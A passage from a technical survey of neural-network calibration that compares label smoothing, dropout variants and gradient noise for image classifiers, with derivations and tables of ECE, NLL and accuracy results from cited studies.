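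The theorem also applies only at the global minimum, and it assumes equally many images per class and at least as many features as classes. It covers changes to the last layer's weights with the features fixed, or to the features with the weights fixed, but not to both at once. It doesn't cover the curvature in earlier layers of a real network. The Hessian has eigenvalues of exactly zero, which would make the condition number infinite, so the calculation excludes them.

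### The first calibration results

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) first made the case for label smoothing as a calibration method in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* They measured ECE with 15 bins, with and without smoothing, and compared the results with temperature scaling. For a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.150. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$ reduced it to 0.024, and temperature scaling of the ordinary network reduced it to 0.021. For Inception-v4 on ImageNet, ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.071. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduced it to 0.035, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.022.

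Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and about half of it on ImageNet, but temperature scaling removed slightly more on both. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ had little effect on accuracy, which rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

Both networks were overconfident to begin with, so their results don't show what smoothing does to a network whose confidence is already about right.

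### Why the right strength depends on accuracy

Label smoothing sets a target confidence that does not depend on how accurate the network will be on new images. Suppose every test prediction had a confidence of 0.91, the target in the ten-class example. A network with 95% test accuracy would be underconfident by 0.04, and one with 75% accuracy would be overconfident by 0.16. Under this assumption, matching confidence to accuracy would require $\alpha = 0.056$ for the more accurate network and $\alpha = 0.28$ for the other.

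Real networks need less smoothing than that, because their confidence is usually lower on test images than on training images. Müller and colleagues saw this in their CIFAR-100 network, where the features of a class's training images formed a tight cluster but those of its validation images spread out towards the other classes.

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang searched for the smoothing strength that gave a 32-layer residual network the lowest ECE on each of several datasets. The best value was $\alpha = 0.01$ on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where accuracy was 95%. It was 0.05 on CIFAR-10, with 90% accuracy, and 0.09, the largest value they tried, on CIFAR-100, with 64%. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 3,000 to 40,000 images, the best strength fell as more data made the network more accurate.

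Too much smoothing can be worse than none. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues, in *The Devil is in the Margin* (2022), varied the strength for a 50-layer residual network on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

| Smoothing strength $\alpha$ | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 65.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 65.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 65.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.121 | 65.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 65.6% |

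Accuracy hardly changed as the targets became softer, so the growing calibration error almost certainly comes from underconfidence. The default smoothing of 0.1 nearly doubled the ECE, even though accuracy was only 65%. The network had little overconfidence to correct on this dataset, which one could not have inferred from its low accuracy alone.

### What remains after temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues also found that smoothing usually doesn't help if an engineer is going to fit a temperature anyway. The following table combines their ECE results with those of Guo, Ross and colleagues, who used $\alpha = 0.05$ throughout.

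| Network and pictures | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, SVHN | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.014 | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.025 | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.195 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.014 | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.019 | Guo, Ross and colleagues |
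| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.065 | Guo, Ross and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 0.105 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.021 | Guo, Ross and colleagues |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing lowered the ECE in five of the six cases. The exception was STL-10, where it raised the ECE. The fitted temperature there was 0.6, which means the smoothed network was underconfident. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had a lower ECE than the smoothed network in five cases and an equal ECE in the other.

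Wang and colleagues chose the smoothing strengths that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before temperature scaling. This makes smoothing look better than it should before scaling, and may make it look worse than it should afterwards. But when they used the best possible temperature at each stage of training, stronger smoothing left a higher ECE, so better strengths for the comparison after scaling would mostly have been weaker ones.

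A single temperature fails to calibrate these networks because they are overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others. After temperature scaling, the CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing was still overconfident on its less certain predictions. A higher temperature would lower those confidences, but it would also lower the confidence of the more certain predictions, which were not overconfident.

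Wang and colleagues think smoothing destroys information about which images are hard. They recorded when the network permanently learned each training image, and treated images learned late as hard. Under ordinary training, the largest logit varied widely across images and tended to separate those learned at different times. Smoothing squeezed these logits into a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped.

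Müller and colleagues had already found a related drawback in knowledge distillation, where a small student network learns from the probabilities produced by a larger teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing instead lowered its error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. Their explanation is that a smoothed teacher gives nearly equal probabilities to all the wrong classes, so the student can't learn from it which pictures of a poodle look more like another breed.

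ECE is a poor test of lost information, though, since a useless network can have an ECE of zero. Wang and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions in the same bin. After binning, the ordinary and smoothed networks had almost equal ECEs on SVHN (0.0068 and 0.0070) and close ones on CIFAR-10 (0.0074 and 0.0094). A more flexible correction can therefore repair much of the miscalibration that temperature scaling leaves, but this doesn't show whether the network's confidence can still separate easy images from hard ones.

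Negative log-likelihood is more informative here, because it also gets worse when a network separates the classes less well. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) tuned every training method by its validation NLL and then fitted a temperature to each network. Smoothed networks had a lower test NLL than ordinary ones in two of five image settings before scaling, but a higher NLL in all five after scaling. With a 50-layer residual network, smoothing raised the NLL after scaling from 0.186 to 0.219 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.849 to 0.895 on CIFAR-100. The difference on Tiny-ImageNet was smaller than the variation between training runs, but the CIFAR-10 differences were much larger than that variation. These results support the suspicion that smoothing does harm that temperature scaling can't undo.

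### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Selective classification shows this drawback more directly. A selective classifier labels a picture only when its confidence is above some threshold and passes the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of pictures it labels. Its mistakes should have lower confidence than its correct answers, but the confidence values themselves can be far too high or too low without doing any harm.

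Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a residual network and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, changing only the smoothing strength between runs. Smoothing slightly reduced the error when the networks classified every image, but increased it when they classified only the images they were most confident about. With error limited to 1%, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images.

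Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had never trained on. They let each network answer the 10% of pictures on which it was most confident, 9,088 in all, and counted the mistakes:

| $\alpha$ | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
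| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

With smoothing at the common setting of 0.1, the residual network made 470 mistakes among its most confident answers, compared with 168 without it. Most of the extra mistakes were on sketches.

This is surprising at first, because smoothing the true class probabilities shrinks them all towards $1/K$ without changing their order. A network that matched the smoothed probabilities perfectly would rank its answers just as well as before. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to images that the network fits badly. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds the following term to the gradient for the largest logit:

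$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the term is 0.09 when the prediction is certainly right, so smoothing lowers the logit, and −0.01 when it is certainly wrong, so smoothing raises the logit slightly.

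The explanation applies best when the network still gets some training images wrong. If it classifies all of them correctly, the extra push is the same for every image. Measurements on test images still fit the explanation. Among predictions made with the same confidence, the largest logit in smoothed networks tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while ordinary networks showed little difference.

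That pattern also suggests a repair. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so confidence doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. Cattelan and Silva's logit normalization ranks predictions by the largest logit divided by a norm of the whole logit vector, which does depend on that level. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, it brought smoothed networks close to ordinary ones and made little difference to the ordinary networks. So at least some of the information about likely mistakes survives smoothing in the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The normalized score is useful only for ranking, however, and isn't a calibrated probability.

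### Smoothing only beyond a margin

Liu and colleagues locate the problem in the shape of the penalty. They show that label smoothing is approximately cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the distances between the largest logit and all the others. Such a penalty pulls every distance towards zero, however small it already is, and at zero the network would have no opinion at all. Their margin-based version penalizes only distances greater than a margin $m$:

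$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The CIFAR-10 experiments used $m = 6$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. With these values, the loss for a correctly classified training image is lowest when every gap is exactly 6, because cross-entropy pushes smaller gaps up and the penalty outweighs it for larger ones. At this minimum, the confidence is 0.978 and the trace of the logit Hessian is 0.043, which is a quarter of the trace for plain smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ but still far from zero.

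The margin version roughly halved ECE compared with plain smoothing. With a 50-layer residual network, it reduced ECE from 0.028 to 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.032 to 0.016 on Tiny-ImageNet. With a 101-layer network, it reduced ECE from 0.052 to 0.028 on a set of bird photographs.

Some of this gain may come from tuning. Liu and colleagues chose the margin on validation data for each task, but kept plain smoothing at $\alpha = 0.05$, a value from earlier papers. A confidence of 0.978 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to plain smoothing with $\alpha$ of about 0.024, so a smaller $\alpha$ might have closed part of the gap. The gap on CIFAR-10 is also much smaller when each bin holds the same number of predictions, with a calibration error of 0.039 for plain smoothing and 0.032 for the margin version.

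Horowitz and Gal tuned each method separately. After temperature scaling, the margin version of label smoothing had a lower NLL than plain smoothing in four of the five image settings, but it beat ordinary cross-entropy only on Tiny-ImageNet.

### A different strength for each image

Both plain and margin-based smoothing apply one rule to all images. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, adjust the strength for each image at each training step:

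$$\alpha_i = 2\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \psi_i \gamma_i}}$$

The number $\gamma_i$ measures how many standard deviations the size of the image's features is above or below the recent average. The network tends to be confident when the features are large. The sign $\psi_i$ is +1 if a small auxiliary network classifies the image as overconfident and −1 if it classifies it as underconfident, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method reacts. The smoothing strength stays between zero and twice the original $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4$, an image whose features are half a standard deviation above average gets a strength of 0.088 if classified as overconfident and 0.012 if classified as underconfident.

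The same adjustment works with the margin penalty. Bahavan and colleagues trained each version of smoothing three times and reported the average ECE. The figures for temperature scaling come from an earlier study with the same training setup.

| Pictures and network | Plain | Plain, per image | Margin | Margin, per image | No smoothing, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
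| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

Setting the strength per image improved plain smoothing in four of the six cases and made it worse in the other two, both of which used the deeper network. It improved the margin version in all six, but the gain on CIFAR-10 was negligible, at about 0.001. Average accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain came from a Vision Transformer on photographs of aircraft, where the ECE fell from 0.205 with plain smoothing to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 69.2% to 73.2% in a single training run.

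There is some evidence that the method also restores part of the lost ranking. Bahavan and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 could recognize CIFAR-100 pictures as unfamiliar. The networks ranked a random familiar picture above a random unfamiliar one 77% of the time with the margin version and 84% of the time with per-image strength.

The advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network with a fitted temperature had a lower ECE than every version of smoothing. On CIFAR-10 it had a higher ECE than all of them, but its ECE of about 0.037 is unusually high for a scaled network. Wang and colleagues got 0.010 on the same dataset with a smaller network. Bahavan and colleagues also don't report the smoothed networks after scaling, so their results don't show whether per-image smoothing avoids the loss found with plain smoothing.

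Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, keeps the training targets unchanged and adds a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy when training images with similar features receive different predicted probabilities. After temperature scaling, it had a lower NLL than ordinary training in all five image settings. On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer residual network, its NLL was 0.794, compared with 0.849 for ordinary training, 0.856 for margin-based smoothing and 0.895 for plain smoothing.

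## Dropout

Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 to reduce overfitting, adds noise to the activations and leaves the targets alone.

### A training step with dropout

During training, dropout sets each activation in the chosen layer to zero with probability $q$ and otherwise multiplies it by $1/(1-q)$. With $q = 0.5$, an activation of 3 becomes either 0 or 6, so its average is still 3. Dropout makes an independent random draw for each activation and each image in the batch. The rest of the forward pass and the gradient computation use the altered activations. The next step uses a new set of draws, known as a mask.

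The rescaling keeps the average input to the next layer the same as without dropout, so engineers can switch dropout off after training without adjusting any weights. The network then needs only one pass per image and gives the same output whenever that image is repeated. But the averages match only until the next nonlinear step. The softmax of the average logits differs from the average of the softmax outputs, and this difference affects calibration.

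### The penalty in the expected loss

Training with random masks lowers the average loss over masks, which is not the ordinary loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derive an approximation to the difference. Dropout changes an activation $h_j$ by $\delta_j = \eta_j h_j$, where $\eta_j$ is $-1$ with probability $q$ and $q/(1-q)$ with probability $1-q$. The mean of $\eta_j$ is zero, and its variance is

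$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

To second order, the loss at the altered activations is

$$\ell(h+\delta) \approx \ell(h) + \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}\,\delta_j + \frac12 \sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j\,\partial h_k}\,\delta_j\delta_k$$

Averaging over masks removes the linear term, because each $\delta_j$ has mean zero. It also removes the products of different activations, because the draws are independent. What remains is a penalty:

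$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h+\delta)] - \ell(h) \approx \frac12 \cdot \frac{q}{1-q} \sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j^2}$$

The penalty weights each squared activation by the curvature of the loss with respect to that activation. The paper's $q/(q-1)$ is a slip, since it would make the penalty negative. If several layers have dropout, their penalties add up.

As with the weights, most of the curvature in an activation comes from the logit Hessian, $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, carried back through the layers above. For the last hidden layer this is exact. With two classes, let $w_j h_j$ be what activation $j$ contributes to the logit difference, and let $s$ be the confidence. The penalty is then

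$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}\; s(1-s) \sum_j (w_j h_j)^2$$

The sum penalizes activations that cancel each other. Contributions of 3 and −1 give a logit difference of 2, as do 1 and 1, but the squares add up to 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. Rescaling the layers leaves every $w_j h_j$ unchanged, so the penalty avoids the problem that Dinh and colleagues found in the Hessian. But like the Hessian, it can vanish when the logits are inflated.

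### How far dropout limits confidence

Suppose four activations contribute equally to the logit difference in favour of the correct class, and $q = 0.5$. With so few activations, one can average the loss over all sixteen masks and check the approximation:

| Logit difference | Confidence | Loss without dropout | Penalty, second-order | Penalty, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
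| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.048 |

The second-order penalty grows until the logit difference is about 2.4 and then shrinks. The exact penalty shrinks much more slowly, because one mask in sixteen removes all four activations and leaves a loss of 0.69. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion may fail when the dropout probability is large. The total loss with dropout still falls as the logits grow, from 0.183 to 0.082 to 0.048, so training pushes the model toward higher confidence.

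Now suppose there are only two activations, one contributing $3c$ to the logit difference and the other $-c$. Without dropout, the difference is $2c$, and training would raise $c$ indefinitely. With dropout, one mask in four keeps only the second activation, which makes the prediction wrong and gives a loss that grows roughly in proportion to $c$. The average loss over masks is lowest at $c \approx 0.37$, where the full network's confidence is only about 0.68. Dropout therefore limits confidence when activations point to different classes, but does little when they all point to the same class.

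### Separating the penalty from the noise

The random masks also make the gradient noisy, which can affect training even if the expected loss stays the same. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss for each example over $k$ masks instead of one. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the gradient noise from dropout by $k$.

They tested this on language models, measuring perplexity, which is the exponential of the average NLL per word. On two small collections of text, validation perplexity got worse as $k$ increased, although with 32 masks it was still better than without dropout. Adding artificial noise with the missing covariance restored the original performance. On Penn Treebank, the smaller collection, the best results were as follows:

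| Training method | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights | 112.0 |
| Dropout penalty with the logit Hessian replaced by the identity matrix | 108.8 |
| Dropout penalty without the noise | 84.5 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Dropout penalty with matching gradient noise | 73.0 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement, and the noise for the rest. Replacing the logit Hessian in the penalty with the identity matrix, which penalizes unstable logits equally whether or not the network is confident, removes nearly all the benefit.

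The noise no longer made much difference on a collection of about 100 million words, where perplexity was 23.4 with one mask and 23.1 with four. None of these experiments used images, so we can't infer from them how large either effect is in an image classifier.

### Flatness with and without dropout

*Dropout in training neural networks* (Zhang, Zhou and Xu, 2021) and *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) compared image classifiers trained with and without dropout. Both papers computed each gradient on the full training set to avoid noise from small batches.

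To measure flatness, they plotted the training loss as the weights moved along a random direction in weight space. They first rescaled the direction so that its part for each filter had the same length as the filter. (A filter is a small group of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position in the image.) This makes the measure less sensitive to the scale of the weights.

| Network | Training pictures | Test accuracy with dropout | Test accuracy without |
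|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| VGG-9, convolutional | 2,048 from CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-20, convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 34.1% |

The loss rose more slowly around the network trained with dropout in all three cases and in a translation model. The two convolutional networks dropped 20% of activations.

The ResNet-20 without dropout was a poor baseline, since the ResNet-32 that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 reached 64% accuracy. The plots also confound flatness with logit size. Once a shift in the weights is large enough to cause mistakes on the training images, larger logits increase the loss from each mistake. A less confident network can therefore look flatter even if equally small shifts change its predictions. Neither paper reports confidence or calibration, so lower confidence remains a possible explanation for the flatter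 plots.

### Noise in the sharp directions

Zhang, Zhou and Xu also found that the gradient noise from dropout was larger in directions where the loss was sharper. They froze a trained network, computed its gradient under thousands of random masks, and measured how much the gradient varied in each direction. The result held whether they measured sharpness by the Hessian eigenvalue or by the width of the interval in which the loss stays below twice its value at the minimum.

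If a random shift of the weights has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, it raises the loss at a minimum by about $\tfrac12\,\text{trace}(H\Sigma)$ on average, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. Noise concentrated in sharp directions raises the loss more than the same amount spread evenly, which should make it harder for training to settle in a sharp minimum. Throughout the training of a small fully connected network, $\text{trace}(H\Sigma)$ was much larger than it would have been for evenly spread noise. The evidence for convolutional networks is more limited. The ResNet-20 measurements cover only the weights of one convolutional layer, at one dropout rate and one learning rate.

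Zhang and Xu found more evidence that the penalty causes the flatness than that the noise does. A correlation between noise and sharpness doesn't establish the cause. They divided dropout's effect into the penalty and a second term. The second term is proportional to the learning rate and to the average squared length of the gradient, so it includes the gradient's variance across masks. They then trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images with each term separately. Adding the penalty to the ordinary loss, without masks, gave almost the same test accuracy as dropout. Adding the second term helped only slightly, and the resulting minima were less flat.

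This differs from the result of Wei and colleagues on small text datasets, where the noise clearly helped. The networks, data and training algorithms are too different to say why the results differ.

### How far the theory reaches

Zhang and Xu base their theory on a fully connected network with one output, squared error, and dropout only after the last hidden layer, a setting in which the penalty formula is exact. They prove that when the penalty is switched on after a two-layer ReLU network has fit its training data perfectly, the trace of the Hessian starts to fall. The theorem covers only this initial decrease, not the minimum that training eventually reaches.

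The penalty also depends on the loss function. Under squared error it keeps its strength however well the network fits, but under cross-entropy it fades as confidence grows, so the theorem doesn't carry over to a classifier that fits its training images with near certainty. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) approximates the whole course of dropout training by a stochastic differential equation, but again only for two-layer networks with squared error.

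The evidence on dropout between convolutional layers is therefore experimental. Besides the flatness plots, Zhang and Xu report that dropout made filters within a layer more alike in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the penalty, which is lower when activations are similar.

### Calibration with dropout switched off

Dropout training lowers the average loss of the masked networks, but predictions normally come from the full network, which can be more confident. In the example with four agreeing activations and a logit difference of 4, the full network's confidence is 0.982, while the average probability over the sixteen masks is 0.932. Ordinary dropout can therefore leave a network overconfident even if the average prediction of its masked versions is calibrated.

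Liu (2026) tested dropout on ImageNet in *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise*, with three training runs per method. Dropping 10% of activations in the last stage of a ResNet-50 raised the ECE from 0.030 to 0.033 and the NLL from 0.931 to 0.942, and accuracy stayed almost the same. The differences are small, but dropout did not improve calibration here. The network was already fairly well calibrated without dropout, so a more overconfident one might benefit. Liu also used only one dropout rate in this comparison.

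*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison of several kinds of dropout, in which the effect on calibration depended strongly on the dropout rate, architecture and depth. A single figure therefore cannot describe dropout's effect on ECE.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues to apply random masks at test time. The network processes each image several times with different masks, and the final prediction is the average of the resulting probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani interpret this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average over many plausible settings of the weights.

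Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested dropout with five passes on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the network with SGD and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. They also measured how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 test pictures from three other sets: SVHN house numbers, corrupted CIFAR-10 and corrupted CIFAR-100. The detection score is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 test picture gets higher confidence than a random picture from the other set, so guessing would give 50%.

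| Measure | SGD, plain | SGD, Monte Carlo | SAM, plain | SAM, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| ECE | 0.0576 | 0.0439 | 0.0324 | 0.0221 |
| Detection, SVHN | 83.9% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 83.0% |
| Detection, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 62.3% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| Detection, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 81.0% |

Monte Carlo dropout reduced the ECE by about a quarter with SGD and a third with SAM. But detection got worse in five of the six cases, and in the sixth, SVHN with SGD, the small gain was well within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues suggest that dropout and SAM together make the network too uncertain. Using only five passes may also contribute, since the average of five random predictions is noisy, which makes the ranking less accurate.

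Averaging five separately trained networks worked much better. It reduced the ECE to 0.0184 with SGD and 0.0109 with SAM, and improved detection in all six cases, but it takes five times as much training.

The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which can also correct overconfidence and might reduce ECE as much as averaging over masks, with only one pass per image. If Tan and colleagues trained the plain networks without dropout, some of the difference comes from the training rather than the averaging.

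### Dropping whole regions

Neighbouring activations in a convolutional layer often carry nearly the same information, so dropping one of them removes little information. Structured dropout removes related activations together. DropBlock removes square regions of a feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces), SpatialDropout removes entire feature maps, and stochastic depth skips whole blocks of layers.

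Suppose nine neighbouring activations each contribute the same amount to the logit difference. Their variances add if dropout removes them independently, but removing all nine together makes the variance of their sum nine times as large, because the whole sum is either kept or lost. The penalty in the second-order expansion is proportional to this variance, so it is also nine times as large at the same dropout rate.

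DropBlock did not improve calibration in Liu's ImageNet experiment. At a strength of 0.1, its ECE was 0.032, compared with 0.030 without noise and 0.033 with ordinary dropout. Its NLL was 0.930, almost the same as without noise.

### Masking the classifier's weights

Ni and colleagues randomly mask the weights of the final classifier instead of activations. Their method, MaC-Cal, first trains a network normally. It then freezes everything below the classifier, replaces the classifier with a small two-layer one, and trains that with masking for 40 more epochs. After each epoch, it adjusts the share of weights it keeps based on the gap between average confidence and a scaled-down training accuracy.

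MaC-Cal had the lowest ECE of all the methods in the comparison, in every combination of network and dataset. These are some of the results:

| Network and pictures | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | MaC-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.144 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

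The masks seem to account for little of this. When Ni and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-100, retraining with masks reduced the ECE only from 0.160 to 0.131. Restricting each update to the unmasked weights then reduced it to 0.029 but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The large drop in ECE is puzzling because, under the paper's formula for the logits, a masked weight already has a gradient of zero, so the restriction should change almost nothing. The version without the restriction presumably applied the masks in some other way.

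The new classifier and the adjustable masking lowered the ECE further, to 0.017, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the main comparison omits temperature scaling, which fits a single number and gave Guo and colleagues an ECE of 0.013 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. MaC-Cal's ECE of 0.014 for the same kind of network is therefore good but not clearly better than temperature scaling. Ni and colleagues also used one fixed random seed, so we don't know how much their results would vary between runs.

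### Spatially correlated noise

Liu's own method multiplies all the feature maps at a layer by the same grid of positive random factors, instead of setting activations to zero. The factors average 1, and neighbouring factors are similar. To make the grid, the method generates a smooth random surface over the feature map, takes the exponential of its height at each point, and divides by the average of these values over the map.

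Liu argues for smooth factors by comparing how often noise reverses the order of two activations. If one activation is larger than another, ordinary dropout preserves their order with probability $1-q$, however large the difference. Smooth positive factors are less likely to reverse the order when the difference is large. They therefore distort clear differences less, but this does not show that the network's confidence will match its accuracy.

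The ImageNet experiment tests the effect on calibration, again with a ResNet-50 and noise in its last stage:

| Noise | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 0.931 | 0.030 |
| Independent, added to activations | 76.5% | 0.930 | 0.032 |
| Correlated, added to activations | 76.5% | 0.944 | 0.037 |
| Correlated, multiplying activations | 76.4% | 0.934 | 0.020 |

Liu found that adding correlated noise to the activations made calibration worse, while multiplying the activations by it made calibration better. Multiplying reduced the ECE by a third, well beyond the variation between runs, but did not improve the NLL, so by that measure the probabilities were no better overall. Liu also found that with stronger noise, the ECE could become very small while accuracy collapsed and the NLL rose sharply, so a low ECE can be misleading.

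The benefit was larger on images with seven kinds of corruption, where the noise reduced the ECE by 46% and the NLL by 3.3% compared with no noise. In a single run with Swin-T, an image transformer, the ECE on ordinary images fell only from 0.076 to 0.074.

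## Noise added to the gradient

Dropout adds noise to the gradient indirectly, by masking activations. Ordinary training has a more direct source of noise, since each small batch of images gives a somewhat different gradient. Some engineers also add random numbers to the gradient on purpose, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Private training adds Gaussian noise to hide the influence of any single training example.

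Deliberate noise and privacy noise each usually have the same strength in every direction of weight space. The direction of mini-batch noise depends on the network and the data, and determines how strongly the noise steers training towards flat minima.

### Gaussian noise that fades during training

Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, add an independent random number to every entry of the gradient $g_t$ at step $t$:

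$$g_t \leftarrow g_t + N(0, \sigma_t^2), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{a}{(1+t)^{0.55}}$$

They chose $a$ from 0.01, 0.3 and 1. With $a = 0.01$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at the first step and 0.008 after 10,000 steps.

"Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks" tests noise as a way to train networks that are hard to train at all. Its image test used a fully connected network with 20 hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST. With crude random starting weights, noise raised the best accuracy in 40 runs from 89.9% to 96.7% and the average from 43.1% to 52.7%. When all the weights started at zero, the network learned nothing without noise, but its best run with noise reached 94.5%. With either of two better methods of choosing the starting weights, average accuracy was about 92% with or without noise.

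Gradient noise also clearly helped models that answer questions. One that reads tables reached perfect accuracy in 9 of 216 runs with noise and in 1 of 216 without. This suggests that the noise mainly helps training recover from a bad start, which modern convolutional classifiers don't usually need.

The schedule comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011 for a different purpose. Langevin sampling tries to draw weights from the Bayesian posterior, a distribution that favours weights according to how well they explain the data and how plausible they were beforehand. Its update is

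$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \nabla U(\theta_t) + N(0,\, 2\alpha_t\tau)$$

Here $U$ is the training loss summed over all examples plus a penalty that expresses the prior, $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and $\tau$ is a temperature, equal to 1 for the posterior. If the step size shrinks slowly towards zero, the weights visit each region in proportion to $e^{-U/\tau}$. In their MNIST experiment, Neelakantan and colleagues instead keep the learning rate fixed while the noise fades, so the weights settle, as in simulated annealing, and do not keep sampling.

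### Noise around a single minimum

A loss with one weight shows how noise and curvature interact. Let $L = \tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and let each step use the gradient $h\theta$ plus independent noise with variance $s^2$. With learning rate $\eta$, a step multiplies the variance $v$ of the weight by $(1-\eta h)^2$ and adds $\eta^2 s^2$. The variance stops changing when

$$v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta^2 s^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{\eta s^2}{h(2-\eta h)}$$

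The average excess loss is $\tfrac12 hv$, or

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

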